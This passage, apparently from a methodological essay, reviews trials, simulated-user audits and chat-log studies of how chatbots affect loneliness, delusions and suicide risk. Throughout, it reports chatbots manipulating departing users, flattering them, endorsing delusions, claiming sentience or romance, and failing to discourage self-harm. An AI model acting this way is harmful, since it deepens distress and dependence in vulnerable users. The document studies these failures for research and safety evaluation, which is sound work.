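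Researchers have assigned members of the general public to chatbots with mildly harmful styles. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,178 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. When participants said goodbye, the companion either replied without manipulation or used one of five manipulative tactics, such as pleading with them not to leave. Most adults can shrug off one such message, so we can't learn much from the experiment about someone who hears such pleas every night.

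### Month-long trials of ordinary chatbots

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials of everyday chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups, which used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three types of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever participants liked).

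On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end of the month. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparisons between groups are more informative, though the differences were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the neutral-voice group ended about 0.04 points less lonely than the text group, and the engaging-voice group about 0.03 points less. Both voice groups were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People given personal topics ended about 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

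Fang and colleagues adjusted even these results for the time people spent chatting, so the comparisons are not purely randomised. The assignment itself affected that time. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.2. Comparing a text user and a voice user who both chat for five minutes a day therefore means comparing a keen text user with a reluctant voice user. To keep the benefit of randomisation, researchers have to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they chatted.

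The trial's most worrying finding is that people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the trial didn't randomise how long people chatted. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both chat more and be lonelier by the fourth. The finding doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, but it is a good reason to run a trial that randomises the amount of use.

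The trial also provides almost no evidence about crises. At the rate for American adults, we would expect about 0.5 suicide attempts among 981 people in four weeks.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, randomised a chatbot's warmth more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the chatbot with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Scaling the vector by different amounts produced five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to behaving like a friend. Users could not easily change a steered model's assigned style. In simulations, requests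 for a different style moved strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions.

The warmer versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when each week's conversations ended. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being (difference 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

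That is strong evidence against a sizeable average effect over a month, but a few people could still have been harmed. If the warm chatbot made 1% of users worse by two standard deviations and affected nobody else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations.

Participants became most attached to moderately warm chatbots, so a trial that tested only the coldest and warmest versions could have missed much of the effect. A colder chatbot isn't necessarily safer. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 15.8% of those who did so with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

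Flattery also had limited effects over three weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomised 1,364 American adults to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no assigned chatbot. The dilemmas included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do some harm. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with other people and their emotional well-being did not differ. This trial is easier to interpret than the earlier comparison of flattery with disapproval because it included a neutral chatbot, whose replies the model revised to remove approving language.

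*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, social health did not differ significantly between the groups, but a trial of that size has 80% power only for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

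Assigning a chatbot to people who don't want one can also distort the result. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them one at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Researchers looking for harm should ask the same question before they randomise. They could then estimate the effect on people who would use a chatbot, and narrow the bounds on the harm share.

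### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also study existing users by paying some of them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and detected any messages participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

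Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. Emotional state and general well-being did not differ significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues for help instead.

The result is plausible but fragile. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. This may explain why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group had ended about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, their absence could account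 for the whole effect. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when they adjusted for measured differences between those who left and those who stayed, but they could not measure how lonely people were after leaving.

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot to get through the night might refuse, and asking them to stop could be dangerous if the chatbot was keeping their distress under control. Researchers who tried this with people in crisis would need to give them another source of support first, so their trial would compare the chatbot with that support rather than with no support.

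### A suicide-prevention programme followed by more self-harm

A programme based on an effective therapy can still do harm. In *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training* (2022), Simon, Shortreed and colleagues tested two programmes on 18,882 outpatients at four American health systems. All the patients had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. One group could take a brief online course in dialectical behaviour therapy skills, with reminders and encouragement from a coach. Another received messages to assess their risk and help with arranging follow-up care. The third continued with usual care.

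The protocol *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes how health systems randomised patients before contacting them. Patients in the control group kept their usual care and never heard from the programme, so they could not be disappointed as people on a waiting list might be. The trial also covered everyone to whom a health system would offer the programme. Simon noted in slides hosted by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2021) that earlier evidence for the full therapy came from "consenting research volunteers", who may be more willing or able to complete it.

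Over 18 months, 162 people in usual care harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 172 in care management and 206 in skills training. The hazard ratio (the rate in one group divided by the rate in another) for skills training against usual care was 1.29, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.64. Physician's Weekly also gives ratios of 1.34 for severe self-harm and 1.17 for a broader definition, but both confidence intervals include 1, the ratio that means no difference.

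The increase was probably real, but it may well have been smaller than 29%. Only about two in five of the people offered skills training actively took part. If the offer affected only those people, and their risk would otherwise have been average, the course must have raised their rate by about 74%, which is a lot for a brief online course. The invitation itself may have upset some people, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

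Simon and colleagues concluded that health systems should not adopt either programme as tested. According to Psychiatric News (2022), they added that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts" to identify and address suicide risk. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that all patients had access to specialist mental health care, so the results might differ for people without it.

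A chatbot that teaches coping skills to suicidal people resembles the online course, and a small trial would be falsely reassuring because it would record too few events to reveal harm. At the same rates, a trial with 106 people per group would record about three events in one group and three or four in the other.

The trial could be this large because researchers didn't have to interview anyone. They identified self-harm from health records and insurance claims, and deaths from state records. This method misses attempts that nobody treated, but it covers people who have stopped answering surveys. To use it in a chatbot trial, researchers would have to get participants' permission to link their chatbot accounts to these records, or recruit participants through a health system, as Simon and colleagues did.

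### An app for patients leaving hospital

Researchers can include people at very high risk in a trial if everyone gets proper care. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* (Bryan, Simon and colleagues, 2025) recruited 339 patients in American psychiatric hospitals who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent. All of them continued to receive standard treatment and also got one of two similar-looking apps, without knowing which. One app taught cognitive behavioural therapy for suicide prevention through a chatbot, videos and actors playing patients, while the other offered safety planning and general information.

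Bryan and colleagues expected about 15 people with the therapy app and 37 with the control app to attempt suicide, based on trials of face-to-face therapy. When they first checked the results, 20 people with the therapy app and 11 with the control app had done so, or 15.7% and 7.9% of patients with any follow-up. The hazard ratio was 2.01, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 4.19.

The other results were mixed. Scores for suicidal thoughts fell by 17.4 points with the therapy app and 14.7 with the control app, a difference just short of statistical significance. When interrupted and aborted attempts are included, 21 people with the therapy app and 19 with the control app made at least one attempt. Among patients who had attempted suicide before the trial, the rate of actual, interrupted and aborted attempts combined was 58% lower with the therapy app. Bryan and colleagues had not planned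 that analysis, and some of them were affiliated with Oui Therapeutics, which developed the app.

The paper reports no difference in the time to a first attempt, but the trial did not settle the question, since its results are compatible with anything from a slight benefit to four times the risk. By chance, more patients with borderline personality disorder ended up in the therapy group, but adjusting for this and other differences only reduced the ratio to 1.94.

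The trial ended early because of its stopping rule. The researchers had planned to check the results after 31, 39 and 47 people had attempted suicide. Repeated checks make a false finding by chance more likely, so such rules require stronger evidence at early checks. At the first check, the results crossed a futility boundary, meaning that the app was very unlikely to prove beneficial if the trial continued. The safety board recommended that the researchers stop enrolling patients.

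This was a sensible way to end a search for benefit, but it didn't settle whether the app caused harm. To detect a difference between 7.9% and 15.7% with 80% power, researchers would need about 265 people in each group, and Bryan and colleagues had follow-up data on 127 and 139. They could not ethically have kept recruiting to prove that the app was dangerous. A trial designed to detect harm should have a separate stopping rule for harm, which requires weaker evidence than a claim of benefit would. After stopping, the researchers should use health records to keep following everyone already enrolled, so that their outcomes aren't lost.

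Bryan and colleagues looked for other harms more carefully than most researchers in therapy-chatbot trials. At each follow-up they asked whether participants had had any physical or mental health problems since the last call. They recorded 198 adverse events with the therapy app and 200 with the control app.

### When people ignore their assignment

Patients completed only 4.4 of the therapy app's 12 modules on average. Among those who had previously attempted suicide, each extra module completed was associated with a 14% lower rate of attempts. As with Kai's heavier users, this may be because patients who were already improving were more willing to continue.

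The usual remedy is to analyse people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards, which is called intention to treat. This keeps the groups comparable, but it dilutes the effect when people in the comparison group use chatbots anyway, which is now hard to prevent. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared people who were asked to use AI for ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes with a group who carried on using AI and the internet as usual.

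Suppose that using a chatbot raises attempts from 3% to 4%, and that people's risk has nothing to do with whether they follow instructions.

| Chatbot users in the comparison group | Chatbot users in the other group | Attempts in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.0% and 4.0% | 5,300 |
| 30% | 80% | 3.3% and 3.8% | 21,500 |
| 30% | 50% | 3.3% and 3.5% | 129,000 |

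The last row is typical of what gentle encouragement might achieve. An encouragement design is the easiest to defend ethically, because everyone remains free to choose, but it needs about 24 times as many people as a trial in which everyone complies.

Researchers can recover the undiluted effect by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. In the second row, 0.5 points divided by 0.5 gives the 1-point rise. This is the effect on people whose use depends on their assignment, and it may not apply to those who would use a chatbot regardless. The calculation also assumes that encouragement affects people only by changing whether they use a chatbot. The trial by Simon and colleagues is a reason for caution about this assumption, since an invitation might do harm by itself.

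### Rescuing people changes the result

Researchers who learn that a participant is about to attempt suicide have to try to help. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes one way of doing this with a mental health chatbot called Sona. Participants answered a question about suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire, and any answer above "not at all" sent an alert to a team of clinicians. In the second phase, a language model also checked each conversation for suicidal statements after it ended. After an alert, a clinician phoned the participant, and sent emails or text messages if they didn't answer.

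| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time until a clinician tried to make contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians responded quickly but failed to reach most people. In the first phase, 48 of the 56 people they never reached kept talking to Sona, but that doesn't show they were safe. Cover was also lacking at weekends, when 11 of the 284 alerts in the second phase arrived.

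Only one of the 71 completed risk assessments in the second phase found an acute risk. That person texted that they had current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach the person's emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police met the person, who denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital. The system had first flagged this person a month earlier, and several attempts to reach them had failed.

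The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any attempts. If such calls work, they will alter the result of a trial. Suppose again that a chatbot raises attempts from 3% to 4%, and that clinicians reach 42% of the people who would otherwise make an attempt and prevent half of those people's attempts.

| Whom clinicians call | Attempts without the chatbot | Attempts with it | Apparent rise |
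|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 points |
| Only people in the chatbot group | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.2 points |
| People in both groups | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.8 points |

If researchers intervene only when they get an alert from a chatbot conversation, their interventions will hide most of the harm. They should therefore screen both groups with the same questionnaire on the same schedule, and respond to the results in the same way. The trial would then need about 6,800 people per group instead of 5,300. Researchers will still get extra alerts from the conversations and can't ignore them, so they should report how many interventions those alerts led to.

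Researchers could also count rescues as bad outcomes, alongside attempts, but it would be better to count only the crises that a clinician confirms as acute, if possible without knowing which group the person is in. Most of Glasner and colleagues' alerts did not lead to an assessment of acute risk. A chatbot that usefully encourages people to admit to suicidal thoughts would trigger more alerts, so counting every alert could make it look dangerous.

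## Testing chatbots on simulated users and replayed conversations

Researchers can't test a chatbot they suspect is dangerous on people in crisis, but they can test it on simulated users without putting anyone at risk. They keep the user's messages fixed or have a language model write them, then change the chatbot or its instructions and compare the replies. They can repeat this thousands of times.

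Testing chatbots this way gives a true counterfactual for their behaviour. Researchers can copy a conversation up to a certain message, send the copy to as many models as they like, and see how each one replies. Each test needs repeating because replies vary from run to run. The method gives no counterfactual for a person's health, because no person takes part in the test. A simulated user could fill in a depression questionnaire after the chat, but the score would only reflect a language model's prediction of how such a person would answer.

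| Design | User's messages | Chatbot's earlier replies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | A language model writes them as the conversation goes on | The tested chatbot's own | The simulated user may not react as a person would |
| Fixed script | A clinician wrote them in advance | The tested chatbot's own | The user never reacts to the replies |
| Replay | A real person wrote them to another chatbot | The other chatbot's | The tested chatbot might never have let the conversation get this far |

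### SIM-VAIL's 30 simulated users

SIM-VAIL is among the most detailed tests with simulated users. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a preprint by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), describes it. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The loops in the title are the kind of feedback that Olisaeloka and colleagues describe for delusions, in which user and chatbot push each other further.

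*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes 30 simulated users, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each user combined one of five conditions with one of six aims. The conditions were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The aims included having a belief confirmed, getting approval for a risky action and playing down symptoms. The supplement contains the users' instructions. For example, one user with psychosis had to describe coincidences in a way that invited the chatbot to find them meaningful, without admitting to wanting confirmation.

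Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Language models then scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including reinforcing distorted beliefs, enabling self-harm, encouraging dependence and stigmatising the user. They scored each of the 6,329 exchanges and each whole conversation, producing about 93,000 ratings. The University of Oxford calls these "clinical ratings", but they all came from language models.

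Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their replies tended to become more concerning as a conversation went on. Of the nine chatbots tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest scores and Grok 4 the worst. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. The newer models in the test were generally safer, except for Grok. The most recent of the nine came out in September 2025, and later models have since superseded all of them.

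In 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, and the conversation continued for at least one more exchange. The simulated users had instructions to push the chatbots towards bad replies, so this figure is a poor guide to how often such replies occur in ordinary conversations. The University of Oxford warns against treating the results as estimates of everyday rates.

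Weilnhammer and colleagues also suggest that reducing one kind of harm could increase another, but their evidence for this is modest. A single gradient from good to bad accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, so a chatbot that did badly on one dimension usually did badly on most others. The next pattern, which separated fostering dependence from harm to others and stigma, accounted for less than 9%. They didn't test whether making a chatbot safer in one respect made it more dangerous in another.

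### Rewriting one message

One of the journal's reviewers objected that rising scores don't prove a loop. A chatbot that got steadily worse whatever the user wrote would produce the same pattern. In the published peer-review file for *A clinically validated framework*, Nour (2026) describes two experiments the researchers added in response. Both began at the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more.

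In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's preceding message to sound less certain and more open to help, then had the chatbot reply again. The new replies were much less concerning. To control for regression to the mean, the researchers also had the chatbot answer the original message a second time.

In the other, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. They compared the chatbot's later replies with those in a matching conversation that kept the original reply.

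| Exchanges after the rewritten reply | Difference in the chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.74 |
| 3 | −0.66 |
| 4 | −0.63 |
| 5 | −0.42 |

A single safer reply improved the next five replies, but by less than one point on a ten-point scale. Some of this improvement may be imitation, since language models tend to match the style of earlier replies in a conversation.

Neither experiment shows how a person would have reacted. The simulated user still had instructions to steer the conversation towards its aim, and it pushed only slightly less after the safer reply. A real user might have calmed down, argued or closed the app. Nour acknowledges that a conclusive analysis would need more realistic simulated users and validated ways of scoring their behaviour.

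### What the clinicians' ratings add

The reviewers also asked for better evidence that the automated scores were right. The researchers recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 usable ratings of 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. The doctors found most of the simulated users' messages realistic, giving an average rating of 4.14 out of 5. Their safety ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the language model's scores, while ratings from two doctors who judged the same exchange had a correlation of only 0.41.

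The doctors agreed more with a language model than with one another, probably because a single doctor's rating is noisy. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, even a perfect measure of what doctors think on average would correlate at only √0.41, or 0.64, with one doctor's ratings. The model's scores correlated at 0.49 with a single doctor's, so they would correlate at about 0.49 ÷ 0.64 = 0.77 with the average of a very large panel. That's fairly good, but the panel itself could be wrong about what helps patients.

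The doctors also weren't chosen for their knowledge of psychosis or suicide. Sixteen of the 27 did not disclose a specialty, and the other 11 included six family doctors and an anaesthetist but no psychiatrist. Veith Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, did score a third of the conversations, and his scores agreed well with the automated ones, but he was also the study's lead author.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and scored the individual exchanges, including its own replies. Only two of its 90 conversations qualified for the rewriting experiments. To check for bias, the researchers had four of the tested models score the conversations. On average, these models rated their own conversations 0.9 points more leniently than the other three did. For Sonnet 4.5 the gap was only 0.21 points, so self-grading probably doesn't explain its good result.

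The researchers tested the models through a programming interface, without the memory, personalisation and extra safety filters that consumer apps may have. The test conversations, at ten exchanges, were also much shorter than some of the cases that prompted this research, which ran to thousands of messages.

### Replaying real delusional conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays real conversations instead of simulating users. The transcripts come from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. For each user message, they gave the model being tested the real conversation up to that point and asked it to reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to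 love the user or discouraging self-harm.

The model's new replies were never added to the conversation. At each message, the model received the original transcript, because nobody knows how the person would have answered a different reply. The test therefore compares many single replies but can't show how a conversation would have developed with the new model. It may underrate a model that would have ended the delusional conversation 200 messages earlier, because that model has to continue from the old chatbot's flattery.

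| Replies from | Promoted delusions | Discouraged self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, promoted delusions slightly less often than GPT-5.4 but was far less likely to discourage harm. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 promoted delusions in 70% of its replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.7, the most advanced Claude model in the test.

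The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% exaggerates GPT-5.4's improvement. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but when Moore and colleagues gave it the same conversations again, it promoted delusions in only 50.3% of its replies. They had selected stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better, and this selection could account for about half of the apparent improvement. Comparing GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Newer models did not always do better, however, as GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

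The automated judge is another source of error. On a set of labelled messages, it agreed with the majority of human labellers 77.9% of the time. If it makes similar errors on every model, it could still rank them correctly, but small differences between models are unreliable.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when Moore and colleagues added the preceding 350 messages. Some of this rise may reflect which conversations they could use, because only messages late in a long conversation have 350 others before them. But even 30.0% is worrying, and tests with short conversations would miss any further deterioration.

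In 2026, Nicholls and colleagues also studied how conversation history alters replies to delusional beliefs. According to Moore and colleagues, Nicholls's team gave models the history of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 test items by hand, which avoids relying on an automated judge. But with only one conversation, it is hard to separate the effect of a long history from the effect of what that history contained.

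### Tests of suicide risk

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests how chatbots respond to simulated users at different levels of suicide risk. The criteria are whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it directly, guides the user towards human help, is supportive, and stays within the limits of what an AI should do. The chatbot's worst behaviour on each criterion determines its grade, so good replies can't make up for a dangerous one.

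In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the grading by simulating 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and having three clinicians rate each one. Newer models have since superseded all three models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and a language model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

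These clinicians agreed more closely than the doctors in the SIM-VAIL study, although the two studies measured agreement differently. They read the whole conversation and were trained to use a detailed 30-item form. All six worked for Spring Health, whose staff ran the study. Detailed rules and shared training make raters more consistent, but raters can apply a rule consistently even if following it doesn't help patients.

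Chatbots seem to be better at recognising a crisis than at getting the user to human help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported this in *TIME* in October. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Scale AI, found the same gap. Clinicians wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do. Muse Spark 1.2 did best of 25 models, meeting 88.4% of the criteria when weighted by importance. The median model met 71.4%. The later Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than version 1.2, at 84.9%.

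In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step that a clinician wanted it to take towards getting the user help. Most of these conversations included some other route to human help, but in 18% of them the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply offered any. Models therefore never pointed the user to human help in about 1.9% (35.3% × 5.5%) of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis.

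A language model drafted reference answers from the list of criteria, and clinicians revised them. These answers met 98.7% of the criteria, but this doesn't show that clinicians would do as well unaided. Rein and colleagues also report that scores depend on reply length, and that they have only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgment of whether a reply is adequate.

Other tests suggest that models have improved but still miss indirect signs of danger. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been clear. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle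 with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases in a test by another organisation, Mpathic, which used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in that test, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies, though newer models have since superseded both.

### Why a better reply can lead to a worse outcome

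All these scores are surrogate outcomes because they measure the chatbot's reply instead of the user's health. Doctors have relied on misleading surrogates before. In the 1980s, they gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

A reply can meet every criterion without helping the user. DistressBench gives credit for directing users to specific sources of help, but the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues provided no evidence that suggesting professional help makes people more likely to seek it. A user may also have already tried the recommended crisis line and found it useless.

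Delusions are harder still, because even experts may disagree about what a good reply is. Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails because the person may stop trusting whoever contradicts them. One of SIM-VAIL's reviewers pointed out that therapy for psychosis tries to understand and change whatever is causing distress and impairment, rather than to challenge beliefs as such. Part of this work is accepting that someone is frightened, which can look much like agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. The doctors' instructions called for gentle challenges that weren't dismissive, but a doctor who reads a single exchange can't see whether the user took the challenge seriously or left the conversation.

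Suppose that 1,000 people in a suicidal crisis start talking to one of two chatbots. (The numbers are invented.) Chatbot A is warm and sometimes too agreeable. Chatbot B is more careful and is better for everyone who keeps talking to it, but many people find it cold and leave, and none of them talk to anyone else.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rating out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| People who stay | 900 | 500 |
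| Attempts among them | 27 (3%) | 10 (2%) |
| People who leave | 100 | 500 |
| Attempts among them | 5 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| All attempts | 32 | 35 |

Chatbot B has the better rating and the lower rate of attempts among its users, but three more people attempt suicide when it replaces Chatbot A. Chatbot B would have to keep more than 60% of its users for there to be fewer attempts overall than with Chatbot A. The result also depends on where people go after they leave. If everyone who left either chatbot reached a crisis line that reduced their risk to 2%, there would be 29 attempts with Chatbot A and 20 with Chatbot B.

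Most tests would miss this problem because their users can't leave the conversation. A fixed script continues regardless of what the chatbot writes, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users continued until they had finished testing the chatbot or reached the limit of ten exchanges.

### How to validate the tests

A test of this kind is useful to the extent that its ratings predict measured changes in real users. Illness could confound a study that rates the replies in real chat logs and checks whether people who got worse replies became more ill, because being ill could itself draw worse replies from the same chatbot. In SIM-VAIL's first rewriting experiment, changing only the user's message changed how concerning the reply was.

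Researchers would need to randomise people to versions of a chatbot that had scored differently, then measure outcomes such as conviction in a delusion, suicidal thoughts and self-harm over weeks or months. The analysis would have to include everyone assigned, especially those who stopped using the chatbot. The test would pass if people given better-rated versions fared better. Two versions would not be enough, because one could have both the better rating and the better outcome by luck, or for a reason unrelated to the rating. Ten versions would give a much clearer answer and could show which of SIM-VAIL's 13 dimensions matter most.

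Existing trials give some reason to doubt that differences in replies lead to equally large differences in health. For example, when researchers varied a chatbot's warmth in the month-long trial, the warmer versions had no detectable average effect on emotional health. That trial did not focus on people in crisis, for whom replies may matter more. A validation study could begin with people at low risk, but a test that predicts their loneliness or mood would not necessarily predict who attempts suicide.

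Researchers could start with some cheaper checks. They could give a simulated user the first half of a real conversation and compare its next message with what the person wrote. They could also check whether simulated users stop replying as often as real ones, and whether test messages resemble real messages. Stamatis and Hull (2026) note that it is unknown how closely simulated test sets match the language of real users. They compared a general model with a chatbot built for mental health support on four published tests, then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which makes that chatbot, so an independent audit would be more convincing. Real conversations are a better guide than simulated ones to what users write and how chatbots answer, but researchers would still have to follow the users over time to learn whether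 a highly rated reply helped them.

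## Inferring influence from the chat logs of people who became delusional

A simulated user can't become delusional, so researchers have also studied the chat logs of people who did. The logs contain the messages in order, so researchers can check whether a chatbot's messages predict what the user writes next. But they can't tell from the logs what the same person would have written, or come to believe, with a different chatbot or with none.

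### The logs of 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had been psychologically harmed while using chatbots. The Stanford-led team found some of them through a survey asking for volunteers, others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and a few through journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Where they could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

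One log has 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and the three longest logs together make up more than half. About half of the logs involved a belief that the AI was sentient, and about half involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as a way to travel faster than light. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. To check the model's labels, three researchers judged each message in a sample of 560. The model missed few messages that most of the researchers flagged, but they rejected 116 of its 299 positive labels. Some codes were much more reliable than others.

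| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that the researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest in the user | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Emphasised a friendship or partnership | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |

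The shares are averages across the 19 logs, so the longest logs don't dominate them. The checks are small, but they suggest that the figures on sentience and romance are much more reliable than those in the last two rows.

All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. In 15 logs, the user expressed romantic interest at least five times. After such a message, the chatbot's odds of soon expressing romantic interest were 7.4 times the usual level, and its odds of soon claiming or implying sentience were 3.9 times the usual level. These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of a single romantic message, because the usual level is calculated from all the logs, including those with hardly any romance, while a chatbot already in a romantic role play would be likely to express affection after almost any message.

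Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. Affection may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express affection.

### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm and 82 were about harming others, then looked at how the chatbot responded. A response could count in more than one category.

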